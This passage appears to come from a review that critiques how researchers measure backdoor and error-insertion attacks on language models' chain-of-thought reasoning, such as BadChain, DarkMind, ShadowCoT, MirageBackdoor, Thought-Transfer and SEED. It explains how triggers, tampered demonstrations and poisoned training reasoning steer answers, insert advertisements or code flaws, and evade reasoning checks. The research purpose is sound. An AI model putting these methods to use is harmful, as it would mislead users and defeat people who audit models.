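| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 74.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (5 options) | 86.4 | 13.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K (open number) | 91.2 | 8.8 | about 0 | 0.0 |

The prediction fits closely, even though Xiang and colleagues measured accuracy without the trigger and ASRt with it, but it fits the other models less well. On StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 had an error rate of 37.6 per cent but an ASRt of 31.9 per cent, possibly because some of its responses contained no usable answer. On CommonsenseQA, the prediction is two or three percentage points too high for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Mistakes probably cluster on the most plausible wrong option, which is the next letter only by chance.

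An ASRt of 25 per cent is a strong result on GSM8K but does not indicate a successful attack on StrategyQA. By the other measures, an attack with no effect has an ASR of zero, a robustness ratio of about 1 and an MSR equal to the model's error rate.

A confused model can also guess right by chance, which makes it look more robust than it is. In the olympiad problems that von Recum and colleagues collected, the 20 most common answers accounted for 52.78 per cent of responses. They kept at most 20 problems for any one answer so that a model could not recover just by guessing a popular number.

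### The limit set by the model's ability

A targeted attack also has a ceiling. Because the planted rule needs a right answer to work on, a model that follows it every time will have an ASRt of about 1 − e. If it follows the rule on a share f of the questions, then:

ASRt = f × (1 − e) + (1 − f) × floor

GPT-4 solves 91.2 per cent of GSM8K and 82.8 per cent of StrategyQA with honest demonstrations, so its ASRt can range from about 0 to 91 on GSM8K but only from 17 to 83 on StrategyQA. With a phrase as the trigger, the reported values are 90.3 and 80.1. Solving for f gives 99 per cent on GSM8K and 96 on StrategyQA, so GPT-4 followed the rule almost every time on both. The ten-point gap in ASRt comes mostly from GPT-4's lower accuracy on StrategyQA. If a model could only guess on a yes-or-no dataset, ASRt would be about 50 per cent whether or not the attack worked.

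The ceiling matters most where models are weak. On the MATH problems, with the phrase trigger and one chain of thought per question, Xiang and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Accuracy with honest demonstrations | ACC with tampered demonstrations | ASR | ASRt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 33.6 | 23.5 | 89.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.6 | 49.1 | 72.9 | 35.0 |

Llama 2 is easier to manipulate than GPT-3.5 when measured by ASR, but harder when measured by ASRt. It wrote the planted step more often but seldom had a correct answer to apply it to. ASR is the better measure of whether a model obeys a planted instruction. ASRt matters to an adversary who needs one particular false number.

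Ability explains only part of the gap. If GPT-3.5 solved 49.1 per cent of the problems and applied the rule to 72.9 per cent of those, its ASRt should be about 36 per cent, close to the reported 35.0. The same calculation for Llama 2 gives 21 per cent, but the reported figure is 6.7, or 8 of its 119 questions. Llama 2 may have made mistakes in the rule's multiplication, or the trigger may have disrupted the earlier steps. Either way, its ASR of 89.1 per cent overstates the adversary's control over its answers.

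### Chance and the clean re-run

A success rate measured on a sample of questions is an estimate. For a rate p measured on n questions, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95 per cent confidence interval for a rate near 50 per cent extends about 10 percentage points either side with 100 questions, 4 with the 500 that Peng and colleagues drew from each dataset, and under 3 with GSM8K's full test set of 1,319. The interval is narrower for rates near 0 or 100 per cent, extending about 4 points either side for a rate of 95 per cent on 100 questions. It is wider for a comparison, so two rates near 50 per cent, each from a different set of 100 questions, need to be about 14 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

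Using the same questions in both runs reduces noise, because only the answers that change contribute to it. Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models on 100 problems for each type of perturbation and found that redundant extra steps lowered accuracy by 0 to 6 points. A 6-point loss could come from 10 answers changing from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The uncertainty on that difference is about 7 points either way, so even the largest of these losses could be due to chance.

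Repeating a small trial many times can also make it seem more precise than it is. Xiang and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 questions each to show that an adversary could choose how many demonstrations to tamper with after testing only 20 questions. They plotted the average with a narrow confidence interval, but an adversary would run only one trial, and a single rate near 50 per cent on 20 questions is uncertain by about 22 points either way. One trial is therefore enough to choose between the options only when their success rates differ greatly.

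Models' randomness is a separate problem that adding more questions does not remove. Xiang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, at which a model's wording varies considerably between runs. Suppose a model always solves 70 of 100 problems, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the last 10. It will get about 80 right in a clean run. In a second clean run, it will get about 5 of those 80 wrong and about 5 of the other 20 right. Accuracy has not changed and the robustness ratio is 1, but the conditional ASR is 6 per cent without any attack.

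Some published rates are about this size. When Peng and colleagues altered a single step in GPT-4o's partial solutions to CommonsenseQA questions, with demonstrations in the prompt, the conditional ASR was 6.9 per cent, but accuracy fell only from 78.2 to 76.4 per cent. So roughly 5 answers in 100 went from right to wrong and between 3 and 4 went from wrong to right, a pattern that random variation would produce. Re-running the same questions with the same settings and no attack would show how much of the 6.9 per cent to subtract.

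Other controls measure narrower effects. On GSM8K, Jiang and colleagues found that random insertions had a success rate of 10.0 per cent, against 14.7 per cent for their full method, so about two thirds of the effect needed no optimisation. Aravindan and Kejriwal compared a corrupted partial solution with a correct one, which isolates the effect of the corruption, but a correct start also gives the model part of the answer. A weak model might solve 40 per cent of the problems unaided, 80 per cent from a correct start and 40 per cent from a corrupted one. Its robustness ratio would be 0.5, although the corrupted text left it no worse off than having no help.

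von Recum and colleagues try to remove ordinary mistakes at the start by testing only problems that every model in the study had solved, which came to 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They reason that any errors must then come from the intervention. That is true only if a model that solved a problem once would solve it again, and some problems will have passed the filter by luck. The filter also favours easy problems, since the weakest model had to solve them too.

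### When a model does the marking

It is hard to write a program that checks whether an explanation is sound or a solution looks suspicious, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes then affect the score.

In the MATCHA experiments, GPT-3.5 judged each explanation by comparing it with the one the tested model had written for the unaltered question. Jiang and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts per dataset by hand and agreed with about 80 per cent of them, which they note is in line with earlier work on such judges. Llama 3 kept the right answer on 53.7 per cent of the GSM8K questions it had originally solved, and the judge rejected about 27 per cent of the explanations for those answers, giving a success rate of 14.7 per cent. If the judge wrongly rejected one in five sound explanations and wrongly accepted one in five faulty ones, the true share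 of faulty explanations would be about 12 per cent, and the success rate would fall by more than half, to under 7 per cent.

The judge is unlikely to wrongly reject a fifth of sound explanations for every model. It rejected only about 9 per cent of Qwen 2.5's surviving explanations, which would be impossible at that error rate. To correct the score, a reader needs to know how often the judge errs in each direction for each model, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show.

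A second model checked whether the altered questions kept their original meaning. Human annotators reviewed a sample and found that the meaning was unchanged in 98 per cent of single-step sums, 94 per cent of GSM8K questions and 88 per cent of StrategyQA questions. So for up to one in eight StrategyQA questions, the "faulty" reasoning might be a reasonable response to a question whose meaning had changed.

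von Recum and colleagues use a model to detect sentences in which a reasoning model doubts its previous steps, and give the judge's errors in each direction. On 400 test sentences, half of them doubtful, it found 99.5 per cent of the doubtful ones but also flagged 12 per cent of the others. Its agreement with the majority of four human annotators was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect. In undisturbed chains of thought, it flagged 15.3 per cent of sentences. If the false alarm rate of 12 per cent applied there too, most of those flags would be mistakes. A comparison between two conditions is safer than either rate alone, provided the judge errs equally often in both.

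To measure how easily users would notice an attack, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4o, and then 20 doctoral students in computer science, whether solutions looked like the product of one. The students judged solutions to MATH and CommonsenseQA questions. They flagged about 97 per cent of BadChain's solutions, and between 15 and 21 per cent of those containing the team's own, subtler errors. They also flagged 8 to 9 per cent of solutions that nobody had attacked, so false alarms account for about half of the lowest rate. The students had at most ten seconds per solution and were told not to check the calculations, so the test measures whether a solution looks odd at a glance. A user who redid the sums would catch more.

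The detection rate also depends on the choice of denominator. When the team planted errors in GPT-4o's solutions to MATH problems by first altering the problem, the judge flagged 3 to 5 per cent of all solutions, but 14.8 per cent of those in which the attack had succeeded. A model that corrects the planted error writes a sound solution with little to detect, so measuring detection over all attempts makes an attack that often fails look stealthy.

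## What happens when worked examples or training data are tampered with?

A BadChain prompt usually mixes clean demonstrations with tampered ones. In a tampered demonstration, the trigger follows the question, and the planted step follows the ordinary reasoning and leads to the false answer. The victim's question comes last, with the trigger attached. Because the clean demonstrations have neither the trigger nor the extra step, the model can learn both the planted step and when to apply it.

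Xiang and colleagues tested two triggers, a short string of symbols resembling a face and a rare phrase, on all six datasets. Each model answered either once or ten times with a majority vote, giving 24 combinations of trigger, dataset and answering method per model. Averaged over these, the share of solutions containing the planted step ranged from 76.6 per cent for Llama 2 to 97.0 per cent for GPT-4. The target answer appeared less often, with the published ASRt figures, averaged in the same way, ranging from 38 to 83 per cent.

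On questions without the trigger, GPT-4 never lost more than 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. Other models were less stable. GPT-3.5's accuracy on trigger-free MATH questions fell from 59.6 to 42.6 per cent when the prompt contained the symbol trigger's demonstrations.

Majority voting gave no protection, because all ten attempts started from the same tampered prompt. The planted step appeared at least as often with voting as without it in 41 of 48 comparisons. Having Llama 2 first split GSM8K problems into smaller questions also made little difference, as the model wrote the planted step in 62.2 per cent of solutions, against 65.7 per cent with ordinary chains of thought.

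### Why the planted step matters

The team compared BadChain with two baselines that have no planted reasoning step. DT-base uses demonstrations without reasoning, while DT-COT keeps the untampered reasoning but follows it with a false answer that contradicts it. Neither baseline exceeded an ASR of 18.3 per cent on any model or dataset, and tampering with more demonstrations did not help.

This is unsurprising in arithmetic, where a model would have to infer a hidden factor of 2.1 from examples in which, say, the reasoning gives 72 and the answer is 151.2. The StrategyQA rule is much easier to infer because it only swaps yes and no. Yet with DT-COT demonstrations and the trigger present, GPT-4 gave the target answer to 22.6 per cent of questions. It got 19.8 per cent wrong without the trigger, so the attack had almost no effect. The planted step therefore seems to matter even when the rule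 is simple.

Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the trigger phrase while it solved GSM8K problems. When the demonstrations contained the planted step, GPT-4 usually explained that the phrase called for an extra operation, an increase by a factor of 2.1, that would not normally apply. With DT-COT demonstrations, it wrote that the phrase had no significant role and remarked that some of the example answers had changed, though not consistently. The researchers conclude that the planted step links the ordinary calculation to the false answer.

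The test is suggestive, but GPT-4 could have explained the connection by restating the prompt, because the planted step in these demonstrations repeats the trigger phrase just before the multiplication. GPT-4 also did not always both explain the rule and follow it. In the most common kind of failure, it explained the rule correctly but rejected the extra step as not belonging in the solution. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the added request disturbed the pattern, since the demonstrations contained no such request.

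As the number of tampered demonstrations rose, GPT-4 wrote the planted step more often on every dataset except CommonsenseQA. With too many, however, its accuracy on questions without the trigger dropped to nearly zero, presumably because too few honest examples remained to show when the rule did not apply. For GSM8K the researchers settled on tampering with four of the eight demonstrations. With GPT-3.5 and the symbol trigger, they tampered with all eight, and the model still solved 69.0 per cent of the problems without the trigger, against 72.2 per cent with honest demonstrations. An adversary would therefore have to find a suitable number for each model.

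### Repeating the experiment

Li and colleagues repeated BadChain with the symbol trigger on five Llama models, using complete test sets instead of small samples. The results for one of them, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, can be compared directly with the original results. All figures are percentages, and the original ones are for a single chain of thought per question.

| Dataset | Accuracy with honest demonstrations: Xiang / Li | Solutions with the planted step: Xiang / Li |
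|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.6 / 50.0 | 65.7 / 94.7 |
| MATH | 33.6 / 22.3 | 82.4 / 45.4 |
| ASDiv | 71.3 / 70.8 | 83.7 / 33.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.5 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 12.9 |
| StrategyQA | 74.7 / 74.6 | 92.6 / 57.3 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 39.0 / 35.9 | 40.0 / 8.8 |

The average falls from about 72 to 42 per cent. Xiang's samples for this model were small, but chance cannot explain gaps of 30 to 50 points. Accuracy with untampered demonstrations is nearly the same in both studies on most datasets, so the models were probably similar. Some difference in setup must have a large effect, but neither study isolates it.

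Across the five models, BadChain was reliable only on GSM8K, where 81 to 99 per cent of solutions contained the planted step. On ASDiv, which has the same kind of word problem, 0.9 to 33.1 per cent did. The replication confirms that the attack can work on other models, but the original study's high averages seem to depend on its particular settings.

The accuracy figures in the repetition are puzzling. With BadChain's demonstrations in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50.0 to 0.8 per cent, and none of the five models scored above 4 per cent. Li and colleagues describe this score as benign accuracy, which would mean that the tampered prompt made the models nearly useless for every user.

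A more likely explanation is that the repetition measured accuracy with the trigger present. On StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no, its reported accuracy and ASRt add up to between 99.6 and 100 per cent for all five models, as they would if both scores came from the same set of answers. In Xiang's results for GPT-4, the two scores add up to about 161 per cent because they come from separate runs. If the repetition did measure accuracy this way, its accuracy scores cannot show whether the backdoor stays hidden from users who never enter the trigger.

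### A rule in the assistant's instructions

BadChain conveys its rule through examples, whereas DarkMind puts the rule in a customised assistant's instructions and so needs no demonstrations. Guo and colleagues designed five triggers that can appear in the model's own reasoning. Two take effect immediately, by swapping a plus for a minus or changing one of the numbers in a sum. With the other three, the model finishes its solution, checks it for a particular symbol, letter or common word, and alters the result if it finds one.

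They tested the attack on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3. The questions came from BadChain's six datasets and two further arithmetic sets, SVAMP and the multiple-choice AQuA-RAT. Their first score, the trigger success rate or TSR, measures whether the rule takes effect when it should and only then:

TSR = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of activations that were supposed to happen, and recall is the share of intended activations that did happen. If the trigger appears in 50 of 100 solutions, and the rule takes effect in 45 of those and in 15 others, precision is 45 ÷ 60, or 75 per cent, recall is 45 ÷ 50, or 90 per cent, and TSR is about 82 per cent. The denominator of their second score, ASRt, includes only the questions with an active trigger, whereas Xiang's team divided by all questions. For the two triggers that act at once, any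 wrong answer counts as a success.

On the five arithmetic datasets, TSR averaged 90 to 92 per cent across models and triggers, and ASRt averaged 71 to 88 per cent. Results on the other datasets varied much more, mainly by model. On the name puzzles, ASRt was 99.3 per cent for o1 but 15.4 per cent for GPT-3.5, which recognised the trigger but made errors in its reasoning.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean questions as negligible, which is true of the stronger models but not of Llama 3. Its accuracy fell from 65.3 to 49.2 per cent on GSM8K with the plus-for-minus rule in its instructions, and from 69.0 to 31.9 per cent on the name puzzles with the letter rule. Users would probably find such an assistant unreliable before anything set off the backdoor. A common trigger also comes up often by accident. When the researchers picked opening questions at random to display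 to new users, addition appeared in the reasoning for 23 per cent of the questions.

The team also ran both attacks on GPT-4o. In the first comparison, the attacks aimed to make the model answer "no" to any StrategyQA question containing the word "of". DarkMind succeeded 93 per cent of the time and BadChain 52 per cent. BadChain probably had no effect, because if about half of the right answers are "no", a model unaffected by the trigger will answer "no" about half the time.

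In the second comparison, with a rare phrase as the trigger, DarkMind reached 96 per cent and BadChain 10 per cent on arithmetic and commonsense questions. The researchers attribute BadChain's fall from its original 97 per cent to its having only one demonstration. The 97 per cent counts planted steps, though, while the 10 per cent counts target answers. GPT-4's original average for target answers was about 83 per cent, so the drop is still very large. One tampered example with no honest example beside it gives a model little from which to infer a rule, while DarkMind states the rule outright. The result is better evidence that BadChain needs several examples than of which attack is stronger when each has the access it was designed for.

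### Bad examples without a trigger

Demonstrations can mislead a model even if nobody has planted a rule in them. People make mistakes when they write solutions, and many demonstrations now come from other language models. Zhou and colleagues built NoRa to measure the effect, using demonstrations that reach correct answers but contain extra thoughts that interrupt the reasoning.

The extra thoughts are either irrelevant or inaccurate. Irrelevant thoughts are true but useless. In one base-9 addition, a step that produces the digit 5 is followed by the remark that Earth has five oceans. Inaccurate thoughts concern the problem but are wrong, such as 5 + 5 = 10 in base 9, where the sum is 11. In both cases, the correct reasoning then continues unchanged.

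The noise has three levels, with an extra thought after about 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the original steps. A base-9 solution with eight steps therefore gains two, four or six extra thoughts. GPT-3.5 received three noisy demonstrations and answered 300 questions per task, five times each. The averages below cover all three levels.

| Task | Clean demonstrations | Irrelevant thoughts, average | Inaccurate thoughts, average | Inaccurate thoughts, highest level |
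|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 46.4 | 32.1 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| Base-11 addition | 23.9 | 14.5 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Commands, same length | 32.7 | 25.4 | 26.0 | 22.7 |
| Commands, longer | 9.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Family relations | 45.7 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 28.3 |

Depending on the task and the level, irrelevant thoughts lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.4 to 19.8 percentage points, and inaccurate ones by 2.2 to 40.4. Inaccurate thoughts did much more damage than irrelevant ones in arithmetic and family relations. In the command tasks the two were about equally harmful, which may mean that the interruption itself was the problem.

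At the highest level of inaccurate noise, GPT-3.5's accuracy on base-9 problems fell from 11.3 per cent with one demonstration to 6.0 per cent with three, below the 7.2 per cent it reached with none. With clean demonstrations, increasing the number from one to three raised accuracy from 24.8 to 46.4 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues also swapped the rationales between demonstrations, so that each question came with the reasoning for another. Base-9 accuracy fell only to 34.5 per cent, a much smaller loss than inaccurate thoughts caused. They conclude that sound steps matter more than steps that match the question. This makes sense for base-9 addition, because a rationale for a different sum still shows the right procedure.

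The number of points lost depends partly on the sampling settings. In the main experiments, which used a temperature of 1, accuracy on base-9 with clean demonstrations was 46.4 per cent. At a temperature of 0 it was 61.0 per cent, and the lowest level of inaccurate noise reduced it to 29.7 per cent. That is a robustness ratio of just under 0.5, about the same as at temperature 1, which supports comparing ratios rather than point losses when two studies sample differently.

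Noise also lowered the accuracy of the study's three other models, by up to 66.8 points for Google's Gemini Pro on base-9 addition. Llama 2 lost no more than 2.2 points on any task, but on base-9 it solved only 4.9 per cent of the problems with clean demonstrations, so its accuracy there could not fall far.

Unlike BadChain's attack, the noise in NoRa has no trigger, so it worsens the model's answers to all of a user's questions. It also doesn't push the model towards any particular answer. An adversary would gain little control from it, but an honest user who collects worked examples from the internet could see the same drop in accuracy.

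### Behaviour trained into a model

An adversary who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on chosen examples), or supplies the examples, can install a backdoor that needs no tampered demonstrations. In *ShadowCoT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) installed such backdoors in four small open models: the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their triggers sound like ordinary requests for careful reasoning. The test questions came from GSM8K, AQuA-RAT, StrategyQA and ProofNet, a set of problems in formal logic.

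Their ASR counts any wrong answer to a question with the trigger. The hijacking success rate (HSR) is the share of solutions in which a given reasoning step differs from the correct one. Both rates were highest for Mistral on AQuA-RAT, with an ASR of 94.4 per cent and an HSR of 89.7 per cent. On questions without the trigger, Mistral's average accuracy fell only from 89.1 to 88.8 per cent.

Because the ASR includes ordinary mistakes, an attack that did nothing to Mistral would still have an ASR of about 11 per cent. Mistral's accuracy before the attack was also surprisingly high, at 92.1 per cent on GSM8K, slightly above what the much larger GPT-4 achieved in Xiang's tests with a single chain of thought. Training on similar problems might explain this. If so, the results may not carry over to ordinary versions of the model.

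Zhao and colleagues found that some models, particularly on GSM8K, gave a wrong answer without making an error in any reasoning step. They call this shortcutting and suggest that the model reacts directly to the trigger without following the altered reasoning. Shortcutting was more common in Llama 2 and the small DeepSeek model than in Mistral. A high attack success rate on easy problems therefore does not necessarily mean that the attack changed the model's reasoning.

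The backdoor was mostly specific to the kind of problem in its training data. When the team trained Mistral on one dataset and tested it on the other three, the attack success rate was 21 to 33 per cent, compared with 88 to 92 per cent on the training dataset. Part of that 21 to 33 per cent comes from the model's normal error rate.

Shortcutting can produce sound reasoning before a wrong answer as a side effect, but Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim for this result in *MirageBackdoor*. They want a triggered model to reason as usual and then give the adversary's answer, because defenders increasingly look for errors in the reasoning. They poisoned 5 per cent of the training examples for three Qwen and two Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on GSM8K, AQuA-RAT, MathQA and ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with explanations.

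Here the ASR is the share of triggered questions that receive the exact target answer, so it is stricter than Zhao's. It averaged between 83.7 and 95.8 per cent for the five models, and their accuracy without the trigger stayed close to that of clean models. Simply training a model to give the target answer when it saw the trigger produced erratic results: one Qwen model reached 100 per cent on ECQA and 0 on AQuA-RAT. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reasoning, because a few altered words at the end have little effect in training against the model's strong tendency to stay consistent with a long chain of thought.

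The team used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning remained sound. For the smallest Qwen model, it accepted an average of 91 per cent of the solutions written with the trigger present. On GSM8K without the trigger, it accepted 92 per cent of the same model's solutions, although only 67 per cent of the answers were correct. At least a quarter of the solutions therefore passed as sound despite ending in an ordinary wrong answer, so the score is better read as a measure of plausibility. The GSM8K rate with the trigger was almost identical, at 93 per cent, so the backdoor did not make the reasoning look any worse.

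Someone who compares the last line of the reasoning with the answer might notice a mismatch. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the check too slow and costly for everyday use.

Both studies also used BadChain as a baseline. Zhao's team measured an average ASR of 80.1 per cent, while Zeng's team measured an average of at most 0.2 per cent on any model. Zhao's looser definition of success explains some of the gap. Zeng's team also applied the attack through fine-tuning, although Xiang's team had designed it for prompts, so the near-zero figures are not a fair test of the original attack.

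The poisoned examples in the ShadowCoT and MirageBackdoor experiments contain wrong answers, which a careful buyer of training data could catch. Chaudhari and colleagues avoid this in Thought-Transfer by altering only the reasoning. Their attack also aims to influence answers to questions very different from those in the poisoned data. In one example, altered reasoning attached to organic chemistry problems leads the trained model to recommend a particular product when a user asks about online privacy. The subject of the question is enough to trigger the behaviour, without any special phrase.

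The researchers tested whether they could make models insert advertisements, distort the explanation of a concept or introduce security flaws into computer code. A response counted as a success if it contained the intended content, such as the product's name. Success rates exceeded 70 per cent in experiments on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. An earlier attempt that used topics as triggers but left the training answers correct succeeded only 5 to 15 per cent of the time, according to the researchers' summary.

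The poisoned models also scored 10 to 15 per cent higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems. The gain probably comes from the reasoning in the dataset, most of which is still sound. Accuracy on clean questions is the usual test of whether a backdoor stays hidden, and here the higher accuracy gives buyers a reason to prefer the poisoned data.

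## What happens when errors are put into the model's own reasoning?

A model can ignore a bad demonstration, but it has to build on its own solution, because each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. It processes an inserted step as it would one it wrote, so a wrong number can carry through to the end. In the apple problem, for example, inserting 23 − 20 = 4 changes the answer to 10. Researchers have inserted errors ranging from a bare wrong answer to a complete false solution. The models almost always recovered in some of these tests and seldom did in others.

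### An answer before the reasoning

The simplest thing to insert is an answer, which Xu, Qi and Xu (2024) studied in *Preemptive Answer "Attacks" on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They prompted the model to state its own answer first and explain it afterwards, and in a second version they also put a false answer in the prompt. Peng and colleagues used both versions as baselines for their own attack, SEED (Stepwise Reasoning Error Disruption). They tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and GPT-4o on 500 questions from each of four datasets, with and without demonstrations in the prompt.

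Averaged over these conditions, the models lost 47 per cent of their originally correct answers when they had to answer first, and 51 per cent when the prompt introduced a false answer. Most of the loss therefore occurred without any false information. This fits the control experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which reasoning placed after the answer gave no better results than no reasoning, because a model that answers first loses the benefit of working the problem out. In 14 of the 32 comparisons, the models lost fewer correct answers when given a false answer than when they had to answer first, so the 51 per cent is poor evidence that they accepted the false answers.

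### Flawed opening steps

SEED supplies the opening of the solution, about 60 per cent of its steps in the main experiments. One version, SEED-S, takes a correct opening and changes a number or word in its last step. The other, SEED-P, takes the opening from the solution to a slightly different problem and puts that problem's answer before it. If the altered apple problem had the cafeteria use 19 apples instead of 20, the opening would read 23 − 19 = 4. The arithmetic is correct, so a model can find the error only by comparing the line with the question.

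Peng and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge from the finished solutions whether someone had attacked the prompt. The table shows the losses averaged over all four datasets and the judge's verdicts averaged over GSM8K and MATH.

| What the method inserts or requires | Originally right answers lost | Solutions the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer first | 47% | 42% |
| A false answer first | 51% | 44% |
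| A correct opening with one altered step (SEED-S) | 29% | 9% |
| An opening from an altered problem (SEED-P) | 51% | 18% |

SEED-P did as much damage as the false answer and was much harder to notice. To make the comparison fair, Peng and colleagues also gave it the same answer-first instruction as the baselines. The loss then rose to 59 per cent, and SEED-P beat both baselines in 28 of 32 comparisons. Part of its effect comes from putting the wrong answer first, since the attack became weaker without it.

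The 51 per cent average for SEED-P is probably a slight underestimate. Eight of the 32 rates behind it are too low to account for the reported falls in accuracy, seven of them by less than five percentage points.

A single altered step did less damage. Peng and colleagues suggest that models pay most attention to the beginning and end of a text and so are likely to notice an inconsistency in the last line. A longer opening did not always make the attack more effective. On MATH problems, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 resisted better when they received more than the usual share of the solution, perhaps because they spent more effort reviewing the existing steps than adding new ones.

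The doctoral students wrongly flagged 8 to 9 per cent of untouched solutions. If GPT-4o had a similar false-alarm rate, then its 9 per cent for SEED-S means that it detected almost nothing. The students agreed with GPT-4o about the baselines, flagging between 36 and 44 per cent of the answer-first solutions. Explanations written to fit an answer apparently look odd even to people who have ten seconds to read them.

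### Five kinds of flaw in a half-finished solution

Peng's team treated all errors alike, but Aravindan and Kejriwal compared five kinds of flaw in partial solutions to GSM8K problems. For each kind, 13 models finished 100 problems, once from a correct opening and once from a flawed one. The accuracies below are averages over the models.

| Flaw in the partial solution | Accuracy after a correct opening | Accuracy after the flawed opening | Loss in points |
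|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 96.4 | 78.4 | 18.0 |
| Changed units | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |
| False expert claim | 96.4 | 93.5 | 2.8 |
| Skipped steps | 95.2 | 93.0 | 2.2 |
| Extra steps | 97.8 | 97.4 | 0.4 |

Wrong calculations were clearly the most harmful, although the effect on individual models ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of 58. In one problem, Mark starts with 14 buttons, Shane gives him three times as many, and Sam asks for half of Mark's buttons. The correct opening is 14 × 3 = 42 and 42 + 14 = 56, and halving 56 leaves Mark with 28. The flawed version changes the second step to 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54, subtracted the result and answered 27. Its own two steps were right, but it never corrected the addition.

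Google's Gemini 3 Flash handled a different problem better. The opening contained the line 40 − 7 = 89, and the model called it a typo, recalculated 33 and reached the right total of $113. Mistral Large, given the same opening, offered to review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then used 33 without pointing out the error.

The two problems also contain different kinds of error. A sum that is off by two looks plausible, but a subtraction that more than doubles the starting number does not. Aravindan and Kejriwal changed results at random, so their average includes both obvious errors and errors that a model could find only by redoing the calculation. An adversary would choose plausible errors, so the 18-point loss may understate the harm that a careful attack could do.

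The other four losses also depend on details of the design. For changed units, the researchers might replace 160 minutes with the equivalent 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o mini was wrong when it then answered 9,600 to a question that asked for minutes. But many GSM8K questions ask only how long something will take, so an answer in seconds is correct even though the program marks it as an error. Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution with this result for this reason.

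The false expert claims were often absurd. One solution correctly stated that three quarters of 4,000 gallons is 3,000, and the next sentence said that the problem's author thought it was −8,528. Most models ignored such statements, and the loss in accuracy was small. This shows that models keep a correct result when nonsense contradicts it, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a plausible claim from an expert.

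A false claim can also lead a model to a wrong answer even if the model doesn't accept the claim. In a problem about someone who adds five squats a day, the opening gave the correct answer of 45 and then a claim that 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, did not use the 4, but reasoned that the daily increase must grow and answered 60. The question's wording, "5 more than the previous day", allows that reading, so the false claim may have prompted the model to look for another interpretation.

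To test the effect of skipped steps, the researchers cut the solution short and asked for the answer immediately. Most models filled in the missing steps, but the weakest one sometimes guessed. In one problem, it gave Rachel's age as 17 when the correct answer was 19.

The extra steps added irrelevant remarks around the correct solution but left it intact. In another version of the problem about Rachel, the remarks mention her year of birth and her favourite number, but the text also states twice that she is 19, so a model could answer correctly by copying that number. The result of 0.4 points therefore suggests that models can ignore irrelevant remarks, but it does not test whether they could work out the answer with those remarks present.

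### Whether the model takes the error for its own

These experiments give the model a faulty step either as part of its own solution or as someone else's draft to complete, and the difference matters a good deal. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, as though the model had written it. In Tsui's illustration, a user asks for 1 + 1, and the text "The answer is 3" appears in one of those two places. The model corrected the mistake and explained addition at some length when it came from the user, but stopped there when the 3 was in its own reply.

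Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its correction rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of a user's message. A model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but only 28 of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 1 − 28 ÷ 80, or 65 per cent. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. The errors came from trivial questions, from GSM8K solutions that another model had added mistakes to, and from genuine mistakes in model-written mathematics. Because the models could correct the same errors in users' messages, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap.

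Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The conversations used to train ordinary chat models contain almost no words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", since people usually publish finished answers and not drafts. The typical example had no such words in five of these collections, while in two collections written by reasoning models it had 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui fine-tuned a model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0 per cent.

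Tsui's comparison of errors in the user's message with errors in the model's own reply has two limits. First, the errors also differ in position, because the model begins a new turn after the user's message but continues mid-turn in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate position from authorship and therefore avoids claiming that models recognise their own authorship. Second, when Tsui collected mistakes that models had made without any intervention and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Most natural mistakes probably persist because the model does not know better, while an adversary's inserted mistake may well be one that the model could have corrected.

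### Interrupting a reasoning model

von Recum and colleagues tested models that do write corrections without being asked. They let nine open reasoning models solve problems in their own way, stopped each solution at one of five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length, and changed the text there. The model then continued eight times from the altered text. The team made seven kinds of change, and in all but one of them altered only the latest step. Across mathematics, science and logic, the experiment produced about 2.9 million continuations. The mathematical part, which the team labels MATH, consists of olympiad problems and has nothing to do with the MATH dataset.

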